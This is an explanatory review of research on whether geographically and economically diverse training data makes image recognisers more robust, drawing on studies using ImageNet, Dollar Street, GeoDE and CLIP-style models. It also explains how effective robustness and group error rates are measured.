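# Does geographic and demographic diversity in training data make models more robust?

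## The question and how it is measured

An image-recognition system is a program that names what a photograph shows. It learns from many example pictures and tends to do badly on things that were rare among them. In one example from *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), six systems, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, labelled photographs of soap from two homes, one in Nepal with an income of $288 a month and one in Britain with $1,890 a month. The labels for the British soap included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser", which are at least related to soap. All six systems labelled the Nepali soap "food", and Microsoft's also labelled it "cheese" and "bread".

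The obvious remedy is to train on pictures from more kinds of home, and people propose the same remedy for speech recognisers that do poorly on some accents and language models that do poorly on some dialects. This is hard to test because new data usually changes both the training mix (the shares of a training set that come from each region, income level, language or group) and the scale (the amount of training data). If a model improves after its makers add 50,000 photographs from Africa and Asia, the cause may be diversity (how many groups the mix covers, and how evenly), or it may be that any 50,000 extra photographs would have helped.

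### Where training pictures come from

Much of the past research on this question has involved ImageNet, a collection of web photographs first released in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words. The standard 2012 version has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and each picture has one label that a person has checked.

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated which countries the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Of the ImageNet pictures they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, a newer collection of about 9 million pictures, over 32% came from the United States and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe, while China and India again supplied 1% and 2%. These shares are rough because the team could locate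 only about 2 million of the Open Images pictures, using web-address data and surrounding text, and pictures with such clues may not be typical.

The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures from communities they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mistake the bridegrooms in those pictures for chain mail armour. In every case the researchers checked, the face drove this answer, not the clothes.

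DeVries and colleagues tested six systems on 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of household item, taken in 264 homes across 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if human annotators judged that any of a system's top five guesses matched the item. All the annotators were in the United States, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased the scoring. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher in homes with monthly incomes above $3,500 than in homes with incomes below $50, and the income pattern held for all six systems. Accuracy was also higher for items from the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso, by 15 to 20 points according to the paper's introduction and about 15 according to its results section. Because poor homes cluster in poor countries, the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income.

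The study suggested two possible causes of the gap, the geography of the training sets and the practice of collecting pictures by searching for English words. The photo site Flickr, for example, returned visibly different pictures for "wedding" and for the Hindi word for wedding. Both explanations were reasonable, but the study trained no models, so it could not show that a different training mix would have closed the gap.

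Newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web pictures, but the geographic imbalance remains. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (*Where Do Images Come From?*, 2026) used a language model to find place names in the captions of three large English-language collections, for pictures of 20 common things such as houses, roads and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures they could locate, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a correlation of 0.82). The shares also varied considerably with caption language, and South America's was 26.4% among Spanish captions.

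More than half of the English captions named no place, and over 80% of those for kitchens and living rooms named none. The evidence of origin is therefore thinnest for household pictures, which are the ones that cause the problems. Basu and colleagues also found that a country with more pictures does not reliably have more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the largest English collection they studied, but its pictures are less varied, mostly showing mountains, scenic views and bridges.

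### How a model learns from captions

Many of the experiments on this question use CLIP-style models, which learn by matching pictures with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 pairs, so there are N × N ways to match a picture with a caption, of which only N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the lists for the N correct matches point in similar directions and the lists for the N² − N incorrect matches do not.

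Once that is done, the model can sort pictures into classes it was not specifically trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a stove", runs the phrases through the text encoder, and assigns each picture to the phrase whose list is closest to the picture's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. "Zero-shot" means only that the model had no labelled examples for the task, and its training data may well have included thousands of captioned pictures of stoves.

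To get broad coverage, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs using 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, which kept common subjects from dominating the data. But they built the list starting from words in the English Wikipedia, and they did not cap the number of pairs from each country.

### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Most tests of how well models recognize household items across the world use one of two collections. One is Dollar Street, which began at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers into homes to record daily life at different incomes. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned the material into a research collection of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, with 289 topic labels. Each image is labeled with the home's country and monthly income, which ranges from $26.99 to $19,671.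 The income figure is an estimate of what each adult in the home consumes, including home-grown rice, adjusted for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 images from India, 45 from Canada and none from Australia.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven types of ImageNet-trained model on the topics that match an ImageNet class. On average, the models' top five guesses included the right label for 18.0% of images in the poorest income quarter and 57.4% in the richest. This 39-point gap is much larger than the 10-point gap in the 2019 study, even though that study compared more extreme incomes. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since the 2019 annotators could accept any answer that fitted the object, while these models had to give a particular ImageNet class.

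Dollar Street also labels many objects by their function. Where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a picture of a hand may be labelled "toothbrush", and DeVries and colleagues noticed pots for cooling food under "refrigerators". In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the collection with the help of language models and found that the topic label did not match the object in the picture in 38.25% of cases on average. They then searched for pictures by function, replacing "bed", for example, with a description of an object that provides a place to sleep. Without any change to the training pictures, the gap between high- and low-income homes in the share of relevant pictures found shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a later model of the same family. The searches by function found fewer of the right pictures overall, so some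 of the narrowing may come from worse results for richer homes. Still, part of what Dollar Street measures is a mismatch between labels and objects, which more diverse photographs would not necessarily fix.

GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has cleaner labels. The researchers paid more than 4,500 people to photograph objects around them and collected 61,940 images of 40 classes, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. They asked for one clearly lit object filling at least a quarter of the frame. They designed the dataset mainly for testing, though they also trained models on it. CLIP scored 85.8% on the European images and 78.7% on the African ones. The gap between regions was far wider for some objects, with CLIP recognising 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia.

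GeoDE's scores also have limits. The team chose object classes that seemed likely to look different from place to place, so a gap on GeoDE does not estimate the gap across all objects. Most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The contributors do paid tasks on smartphones, so they are unlikely to live in the very poorest homes, which Dollar Street does include.

### Three measures that can disagree

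A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers call the unfamiliar data out-of-distribution, and they can measure how well a model performs on it in at least three ways.

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across the whole test set. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on the makeup of the test set. If nine in ten pictures come from rich homes, accuracy on pictures from poor homes has little effect on the average. The accuracy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

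Effective robustness is less intuitive. Models that do better on ordinary test pictures generally do better on unfamiliar ones too, so a higher score on the unfamiliar pictures may only mean that the model is better all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took 78 standard ImageNet models, plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data, and fitted a line. For a model f, effective robustness is then

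ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the line's prediction of the second from the first. A model on the line scores zero.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose the ordinary test uses pictures from richer homes, and the shifted test uses an equal number from poorer homes. The fitted line predicts 60% accuracy on poorer homes for a model with 70% on richer homes, 72% for a model with 85%, and 57% for a model with 66%.

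| Model | Richer homes | Poorer homes | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points | 0 |
| New | 85% | 68% | 76.5% | 17 points | −4 points |
| Cautious | 66% | 62% | 64% | 4 points | +5 points |

The new model is better than the old one for both richer and poorer homes, with a gain of 8 points for poorer homes. But the gap between the two groups is wider than it was with the old model. The new model's effective robustness is also negative, because models that do as well on richer homes normally do better on poorer homes than this one does. The cautious model has a narrower gap and higher effective robustness than the new model, but it would be the worse choice for both kinds of home.

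Real models can improve for every group while the gap between groups widens or barely changes. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, reports that on 1,600 Dollar Street images the models its method favoured did better for all income groups but gained more points on higher-income homes. On GeoDE, CLIP beat an ImageNet-trained model by about 16 points in both Europe and Africa. The gap between the two regions was 7.2 points for the ImageNet-trained model and 7.1 for CLIP.

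Effective robustness is less reliable for comparing models with different training data, because the line β depends on a single ordinary test set, usually ImageNet. The comparison is fair when all the models trained on ImageNet, but doubtful when one learned from web captions, since ImageNet differs somewhat from that model's training data. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that the effective robustness of CLIP-style models shrank when they controlled for accuracy on several ordinary test sets that together covered what each model had trained on.

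Speech research counts errors instead of right answers. To get the word error rate (WER), a scorer lines up the system's transcript with the correct one using the fewest possible edits, and then, as *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) sets out, computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S counts wrong words, D missing words, I extra words, and N the words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn the lights off in the kitchen" and the system writes "turn the light off in kitchen", there is one wrong word and one missing word out of seven, a WER of about 29%. Lower is better, and because extra words count, the rate can pass 100%. For Mandarin, which has no spaces between words, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) counts each Chinese character as a unit; the character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Gaps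 in error rates need a second look too. If a new system cuts one accent's WER from 10% to 5% and another's from 30% to 15%, the gap has halved in points, yet speakers with the second accent still suffer three times as many errors.

### Covered and unseen groups

If a developer adds photographs from Nigeria and Indonesia to a training set, recognition may improve in those countries, which would be useful but not very surprising. It may also improve in Peru, which supplied no photographs. That would be a much stronger result, because nobody can collect data from every town, accent and hospital in advance.

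*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test problems built on real distribution shifts, makes this distinction precise. It treats all the data as a mixture of groups, where each group d makes up a share q_d of the training set. A covered group has a share above zero, and the risk is that this share is too small for the model to serve the group well. *WILDS* calls this case subpopulation shift and usually judges a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group. An unseen group has a share of zero, so the model has to apply what it learned from other groups. *WILDS* calls this case domain generalization and usually measures average performance over the new groups.

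The line between seen and unseen groups is blurry, because a group may be present in the training data but extremely rare. The distinction also depends on how large the groups are. Under GeoDE's regions, a model trained on pictures from Egypt counts as trained on Africa, though its training data may include no pictures of Nigerian kitchens. Even if researchers leave every African photograph out of the last stage of a CLIP-style model's training, the hundreds of millions of captioned images it was trained on earlier will have included some. "Unseen" therefore always refers to a particular body of training data, and a gain on an unseen group is only as impressive as the evidence that the model had not already been trained on that group.

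## How to tell diversity from scale

When a developer adds photographs from Africa and Asia to a mostly European training set, more changes than the set's size and geographic mix. The new photographs probably come from a different source, perhaps paid phone users instead of a photo-sharing site, so they differ in framing, lighting and resolution. Different people probably labelled them, perhaps by different rules. Any of these differences could explain an improvement.

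Comparing training sets of equal size does not remove these other differences. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), a paper on finding farm field boundaries in overhead images, compares two collections at 45,000 images each. The model trained on the more varied collection scored 0.597 on a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the other model scored 0.358. But the collections also differed in image resolution and the rules for drawing boundaries, and the researchers acknowledge that equal counts do not control for these differences.

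Equal totals can also hide a change in which groups the training data covers. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained models to predict how traffic would move and tested them on recordings from Miami and Austin. One model trained on 63,000 scenes from a dataset covering Boston, Singapore and other cities. Another trained on 63,000 scenes drawn at random from that dataset and a second one combined, and its average prediction error was 16.5% lower. Jaiswal credits geographic diversity, but the second dataset came from Miami and Austin and made up about three quarters of the combined pool. The mixed model had therefore trained on the test cities, which would explain its lower error without any benefit from diversity. A third model, trained on 200,000 scenes from Miami and Austin alone, did worse than the mixed one. That would be better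 evidence for diversity, but the training became unstable and Jaiswal ran it only once.

### Swapping, enlarging and holding back

A fixed-budget comparison changes the training mix but keeps the number of examples, or the amount of computation, the same. A researcher might replace 5,000 web photographs in a training set with 5,000 from GeoDE. If the model improves, the number of examples cannot be the reason. But if the discarded photographs were badly labelled, almost any replacement would help. It is safer to draw both sets from one collection, with the same instructions and labels, and change only where the photographs come from.

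The researcher also has to say whether the total counts only unique examples or all examples seen, including repeats. A model shown 500 photographs from Kenya ten times each sees 5,000 examples but only 500 different pictures.

Researchers can measure the effect of scale by changing the size of a dataset while keeping its mix the same. Taori and colleagues did this by randomly shrinking ImageNet to between a half and a thirty-second of its unique images. Models trained on the smaller sets were less accurate, but their effective robustness on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test did not change. At every size, accuracy on the new pictures was about what accuracy on the ordinary test predicted. More of the same data therefore helped on unfamiliar pictures only by making the model more accurate overall.

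This design cannot test the effect of training sets larger than the largest one used. The researchers suggest that dataset size might start to affect robustness only once ordinary accuracy has almost stopped rising. Their models with much larger training sets do not settle the matter, because those sets differ in source as well as size. A model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, while some models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5 points.

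To test whether variety helps unseen groups, researchers must leave every example from a group out of training and then test on that group. Neither a swap nor an enlargement tests this. The result depends heavily on which group they hold out. In *CFC26* (2026), a study of counting fish in sonar recordings, adding more locations to the training data seemed to hurt performance at one river, the Dungeness, by diluting the data most relevant to it. But a model trained on the narrower set did badly on rivers unlike the ones it covered. A researcher who had tested only on the Dungeness would have concluded that variety was harmful.

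*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) combines these designs in an unusually clean experiment on robot navigation. It used 4,565 hours of recordings of people steering small pavement robots over the internet, from 161 locations in 35 countries. The researchers trained 21 models on different subsets of the recordings and tested them by using them to drive robots in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. They excluded all training data from within 95 km of the test sites.

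When the researchers spread the same total hours of data over more locations, the robots generally completed more of their routes. Adding hours at the same locations made almost no difference, and two hours per location seemed to be enough. In their fitted curve, failures fell by about 15% each time the number of locations doubled. The same type of robot collected all the data, which removes many of the usual confounds.

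The result has limitations. Models trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site, so some places evidently supply worse data than others. There were only four test sites, and although a 95 km gap makes a site new to the model, its country may still appear in the training data. *EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person recordings for teaching robots, also suggests that diversity helps. In experiments with fixed budgets on two tasks, folding clothes and putting a cup on a saucer, training on more scenes reduced prediction error in scenes from other laboratories.

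### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the value of a group's own examples from the value of the total. For group g, it is

error ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The first term falls as the group's own count grows, and σ_g² sets how large that term is. The second falls as the total grows, and τ_g² sets its size. The exponents p and q, both above zero, control how quickly the terms shrink. The last term, δ_g, is a floor, the error that would remain however much data the developer collected.

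A model that predicts rents in two cities shows why both counts might matter. Suppose each extra square metre adds the same amount to the rent in both cities, but one city has a higher starting rent. The model can learn the price of a square metre from examples in either city, but it can learn a city's starting rent only from that city's examples. Rolf and colleagues work through a simple linear case of this kind, in which the first term falls as 1/n_g and the second roughly as 1/n.

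An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a group's error is

error = 2/√(group count) + 1/√(total) + 0.05,

and the group supplies 5% of a training set of 10,000 examples.

| Training set | Group's examples | Total examples | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5% share | 500 | 10,000 | 0.149 |
| Twice the data, 5% share | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.120 |
| Same total, 20% share | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.105 |
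| Enlarged to match, 5% share | about 1,650 | about 33,000 | 0.105 |

Doubling the data helps, but raising the group's share to 20% helps more and requires no increase in the total. Getting the same result at a 5% share would take about 33,000 examples. If the same formula applies to the majority, its error rises only from 0.081 to 0.082 when its share drops from 95% to 80%, because it already has thousands of examples and adding more barely reduces error.

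Rolf and colleagues generalize this. If γ_g is a group's share of the population and all groups have the same exponent p, the training mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). When groups differ only in size, the smaller ones get more than their share of the population. In the invented example, a group that makes up 5% of users should get about 12% of the training set, even if the developer cares only about average error.

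The formula can't predict the error for a group with no examples, because its first term becomes infinite when n_g is zero. Rolf and colleagues apply it only above a minimum group count, which they set at between 50 and 2,500 in their main fits. The formula also treats all data from other groups as interchangeable, so the predicted error is the same whether the other 9,500 examples come from one country or from fifty. It can therefore show what a group gains from its own data, but not whether variety among the other groups helps.

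The researchers tested it on five datasets, each split into two groups: small pictures (animals and vehicles), skin-lesion images (older and younger patients), book reviews (history and fantasy), online-course records (by education), and census records (by sex). They first varied the mix of the two groups while keeping the total fixed, then varied the total as well, which gave them 1,240 results per dataset to fit. They trained the image models with fewer passes through the larger sets, so that each model got about the same amount of training and differed mainly in how many unique examples it saw.

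The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the relative weight of the terms varied a lot. A group's own count explained nearly everything for the animals and vehicles, but the total count also mattered for the book reviews. Images of older patients' skin helped with younger patients, while images of younger patients did almost nothing for older ones.

The formula's fitted numbers were unstable, because quite different values could describe the same results. This matters when using the formula to plan data collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated such planning by fitting the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and calculating what share of a new set of 40,000 should be history reviews. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share ranged from almost zero to 82%, while the best share in hindsight was 7%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave the worse-served genre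 a lower error than an even split did, but a developer with only one pilot sample could be badly misled.

More data can also make a model worse, which the formula does not account for. In a larger version of the training set, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images. All 7,401 were benign, and many could be recognised by coloured dots in the picture. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other exceptions in medical data include subgroups whose accuracy hardly depends on their share of the data, and hospitals whose data makes a model worse when added.

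### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Researchers had the same problem separating causes when CLIP appeared in 2021. Models trained on ImageNet typically lost about 12 points of accuracy on the newly collected version of its test, while CLIP lost about 6. But CLIP was trained on far more images than the ImageNet models, from a different source, and it learned from captions by a different method. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these differences was responsible.

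They first recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained a CLIP-style model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images for both. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to the original CLIP, so captions alone did not explain CLIP's robustness.

The researchers then turned to YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They trained a model on the pictures without any text, then taught it classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP-style model, and was about as robust. In further tests, they found little or no benefit from the matching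 method or from the phrases used to name classes. To rule out size, they relied on earlier work, including the shrinking experiments of Taori and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the "more diverse training distribution" was the main cause of CLIP's robustness gains. Their experiments support the claim that the choice of training pictures matters a great deal, but they don't show that diversity is the reason, because they compared collections that differed in many ways and did not vary diversity by itself. Both the captioned ImageNet pictures and YFCC-15M came from Flickr, so a wider range of websites can't explain the difference in robustness between models trained on them. The tests also didn't sort pictures by country or income. They included sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles, and a model can get better at those without getting better at recognizing stoves in East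 Asia.

The robustness comparison later turned out to depend on which dataset supplied the ordinary test. When Shi and colleagues compared models trained on YFCC with models trained on ImageNet, the YFCC models generally looked more robust if the ordinary test came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust if it came from YFCC. Models had lower ordinary accuracy when the test came from the other group's training source, so the line predicted lower accuracy for them and they appeared more robust.

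In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining pictures from several sources makes models more robust. They used six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures, including ones from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No collection was best on every test. For example, models trained on Shutterstock pictures did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions.

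The researchers then trained models on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection gathered from across the web, for the same total of 15 million they had used from each source alone. The mixture's effective robustness fell between that of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the researchers changed the proportions. Training on all 30 million pictures gave nearly the same line as the 15 million mixture.

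They also offered a mathematical explanation based on a simple two-class problem. A model trained on one source learns a direction along which to separate the classes, and a model trained on a mixture learns a weighted average of those directions. The slope of the line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy depends on how well the learned direction suits each test, so the mixture's slope falls between the slopes of its sources. The amount of data does not affect the slope, which would explain why doubling the mixture did not move the line.

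Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to test each source separately and take more from the better ones, instead of sampling from everything for the sake of diversity. That is good advice for developers who know which shift their model will face. Those who don't know might prefer the mixture, which falls between the most and least robust sources on every test. The result also concerns effective robustness, not accuracy, so a larger mixture can still get more unfamiliar pictures right without changing its effective robustness. Their sources are websites that each already contain pictures from many countries, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing regions would have the same effect.

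*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of models trained in two rounds, found that the quantity of first-round data mattered most. The researchers first trained models on various sets of pictures, then trained them further to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on photographs from new cameras. Cutting the first training set from 150,000 pictures towards 5,000 steadily reduced robustness. But at a fixed 60,000 pictures, it made no difference whether the set had more classes or more pictures of each class. First-round training on objects gave about the same robustness as first-round training on animals. These results do not directly contradict the CLIP studies, whose main models had no second round of training on the task, but they do show that "diversity"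 can mean several things, and that a greater variety of object classes may not make a model more robust to new places.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether variety helps CLIP-style models with something unseen, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They held back whole styles of picture and kept the training sets at comparable sizes. Models trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of sketches. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when the training set also included clip art, paintings and other styles, but still no added sketches. It reached 44.3% when sketches of the tested objects were included too. Adding other styles therefore gave a little over two fifths of the improvement that came from adding both. But some added styles slightly reduced accuracy on the style being tested, and the models failed on very rough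 doodles even when the training set was varied.

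## Household photographs from six world regions

Using the photographs they had collected for GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues sorted training pictures by country, which none of the CLIP experiments did. Their two training sets each held 38,353 unique pictures. One came entirely from ImageNet, and the other included 29,820 pictures from GeoDE.

### Replacing three quarters of a training set

For the ImageNet version, the researchers matched GeoDE's 40 classes to classes in the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million pictures, for all but "backyard" and "toothpaste". For the other version, they replaced ImageNet pictures with 4,970 GeoDE pictures from each of the six regions, class by class, which left 8,533 ImageNet pictures. The number of pictures of each object stayed the same, so the result can't come from having more pictures of any object.

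Only the final step of the network learned from these pictures. An image network passes a picture x through many layers that turn it into a list of numbers, h(x), called its features. The last layer then gives each class k a score,

score_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Ramaswamy and colleagues left h alone and fitted only the weights and constants. They took h from a network trained without labels on PASS, a set of 1.4 million Flickr pictures with no people in them, mostly from North America and Western Europe. When they retrained a whole network instead, the trend was the same but noisier.

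Both models then took the same test, on GeoDE pictures held back from training.

| Region | ImageNet only | Mostly GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| Average | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |

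Accuracy on European pictures rose by 20.1 points, probably not because European pictures had been scarce, since ImageNet already has many. Whatever caused that gain probably helped in the other regions too. Africa gained only 3.9 points more than Europe, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.2 points to 3.3. East Asia gained 3.0 points more than Europe, while West Asia and Southeast Asia gained slightly less than Europe. These differences are a better guide to what the regional mix contributed than the 20.9-point average gain.

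The narrower gap is also less impressive in relative terms. The ImageNet model made 24% more mistakes on African pictures than on European ones (error rates of 37.3% and 30.1%). The GeoDE model made far fewer mistakes on both, but 33% more on African pictures than on European ones (13.3% and 10.0%).

The features were learned from mostly Western photographs but still supported 86.7% accuracy on African ones. For these 38 objects, at least, the features seem to have already contained much of the necessary information, and the last layer seems to have lacked suitable labelled examples.

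### Was it the regions or the way people took the pictures?

The gain in Europe is most likely because GeoDE's training and test pictures came from the same process. Paid phone users took them all, following the same instructions, while ImageNet's pictures came from people who had posted them on the web for their own reasons. A model trained on GeoDE can therefore learn how GeoDE pictures tend to look, which helps on a GeoDE test whatever the country.

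Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which collection a picture came from. It was right 96.0% of the time for GeoDE against ImageNet and 96.1% for GeoDE against Dollar Street. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in the objects and countries pictured, but the collections still differed when the researchers compared pictures of the same object from the same region.

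They also measured how much it helps to train and test on pictures from the same collection, using 13 classes that GeoDE and Dollar Street share. On Dollar Street test pictures, a model trained on 250 other Dollar Street pictures did as well as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. On GeoDE test pictures, a model trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. The researchers take the second result as a sign that a GeoDE picture is more useful for training. Both results fit a simpler reading, that a picture collected the same way as the test pictures is as useful as at least a dozen collected another way. Both collections span several continents, so a lack of geographic diversity does not obviously explain either result.

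For this reason, Dollar Street is a more informative test of the 38,353-picture models, as it supplied none of their training pictures. Average accuracy on the 13 shared classes rose from 60% to 69%. (A plain average of the published class scores gives 67% and 74%, so the researchers may have given more weight to classes with more pictures.) Recognition of light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, cleaning equipment from 19% to 36%, and hand soap from 49% to 65%.

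Three classes got worse. Dustbins fell from 76% to 68%, stoves from 89% to 85% and medicine from 80% to 78%. The drop for stoves is surprising because they are the standard example of an object that looks different around the world. One possible reason is that GeoDE's organisers, after getting too few pictures, told contributors that a stove meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, while Dollar Street's stove category also includes charcoal stoves. If so, the new pictures covered more countries but fewer kinds of stove.

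The 9-point gain on Dollar Street, a separate dataset, is decent evidence that training on GeoDE helps models on other datasets, but weaker evidence that geographic diversity caused the gain. GeoDE and Dollar Street both show ordinary things that people own and use, while web pictures more often show things somebody thought worth posting. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that GeoDE's stoves look more used than ImageNet's. Photographs of ordinary British kitchens might therefore have produced some of the same gain. The published Dollar Street scores are broken down by object, not by country or income, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for poorer homes.

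Another experiment in the same paper measures the effect of geography more directly. The researchers started again from the 38,353 ImageNet pictures and replaced growing numbers of them with GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. After each swap, they tested the model on that region and on Europe, or on the Americas when the new pictures came from Europe. The European test pictures were collected the same way as the new training pictures but came from a different region, so a rise in performance on Europe estimates the benefit of the collection method. Any extra rise in the region itself estimates the benefit of local pictures.

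Accuracy rose in both places, but more in the region that had supplied the pictures. It was still rising when the researchers ran out of pictures. They show these results as curves, without figures for the size of the difference, but the direction supports the modest regional effect in the table. A group's own pictures help that group beyond the benefit of matching the test's style.

The objects that gained most were much the same whichever region supplied the pictures. Spices, dustbins and cleaning equipment were among the top five for Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia and West Asia. Yet dustbins lost the most of any class on Dollar Street. So some of the learning on GeoDE was probably about what its contributors and checkers meant by "dustbin", especially as GeoDE has a separate "waste container" class.

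None of this properly tests how models perform on unseen groups. Higher accuracy on European pictures after adding African ones isn't evidence of that, because ImageNet already contains European pictures and the two sets share a style. A cleaner experiment would train one model on 4,970 European GeoDE pictures and another on 4,970 drawn evenly from all six regions, then test both on Dollar Street. GeoDE has enough pictures for this experiment, but the paper does not include it.

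### Training on Dollar Street itself

The largest reported gains come from models trained on Dollar Street. In the paper that introduced the dataset, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues took the 21,536 pictures whose topics matched an ImageNet class, used about 60% for training and kept 20% for the test. They kept each family's pictures on the same side of the split, so a model could not score well by remembering a particular kitchen. They then fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image network, by continuing the training of an already trained model on the new pictures.

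The fine-tuned model's top five guesses included the right label 75.0% of the time on average, with similar results for every income quarter. IEEE Spectrum reported accuracy of at least 70% in each, so the earlier 39-point gap between the richest and poorest quarters had almost disappeared. Part of the improvement was unrelated to poverty, since accuracy apparently rose by well over 10 points in the richest homes too.

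Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) mainly compared 98 existing models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, but they also tried a lighter form of retraining. They took a vision transformer (another common type of network) trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, with five passes through Dollar Street's training pictures. They scored only the model's first guess for each picture.

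| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Dollar Street regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE regional gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The 53-point gain on Dollar Street is startling for a change to one layer, but much of it probably comes from how answers were scored rather than from better recognition. The original model could answer only with ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so the researchers needed a list pairing each Dollar Street topic with an ImageNet class, and many of the pairs are poor. A picture filed under "everyday shoes" counted as correct only if the model answered "running shoe". The required answer was "tile roof" for "ceiling", "medicine cabinet" for "medication" and "manufactured home" for "home". A model that correctly recognised a sandal, a plaster ceiling or a mud-brick house would have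 been marked wrong.

Retraining the last layer fixes this without teaching the model anything about the objects. The new layer learns to answer "running shoe" for whatever Dollar Street's photographers filed under "everyday shoes", and it learns that only about 60 of the 1,000 possible answers occur. Poorly chosen labels may also have inflated the original regional gap, since "manufactured home" and "running shoe" presumably fit some countries better than others.

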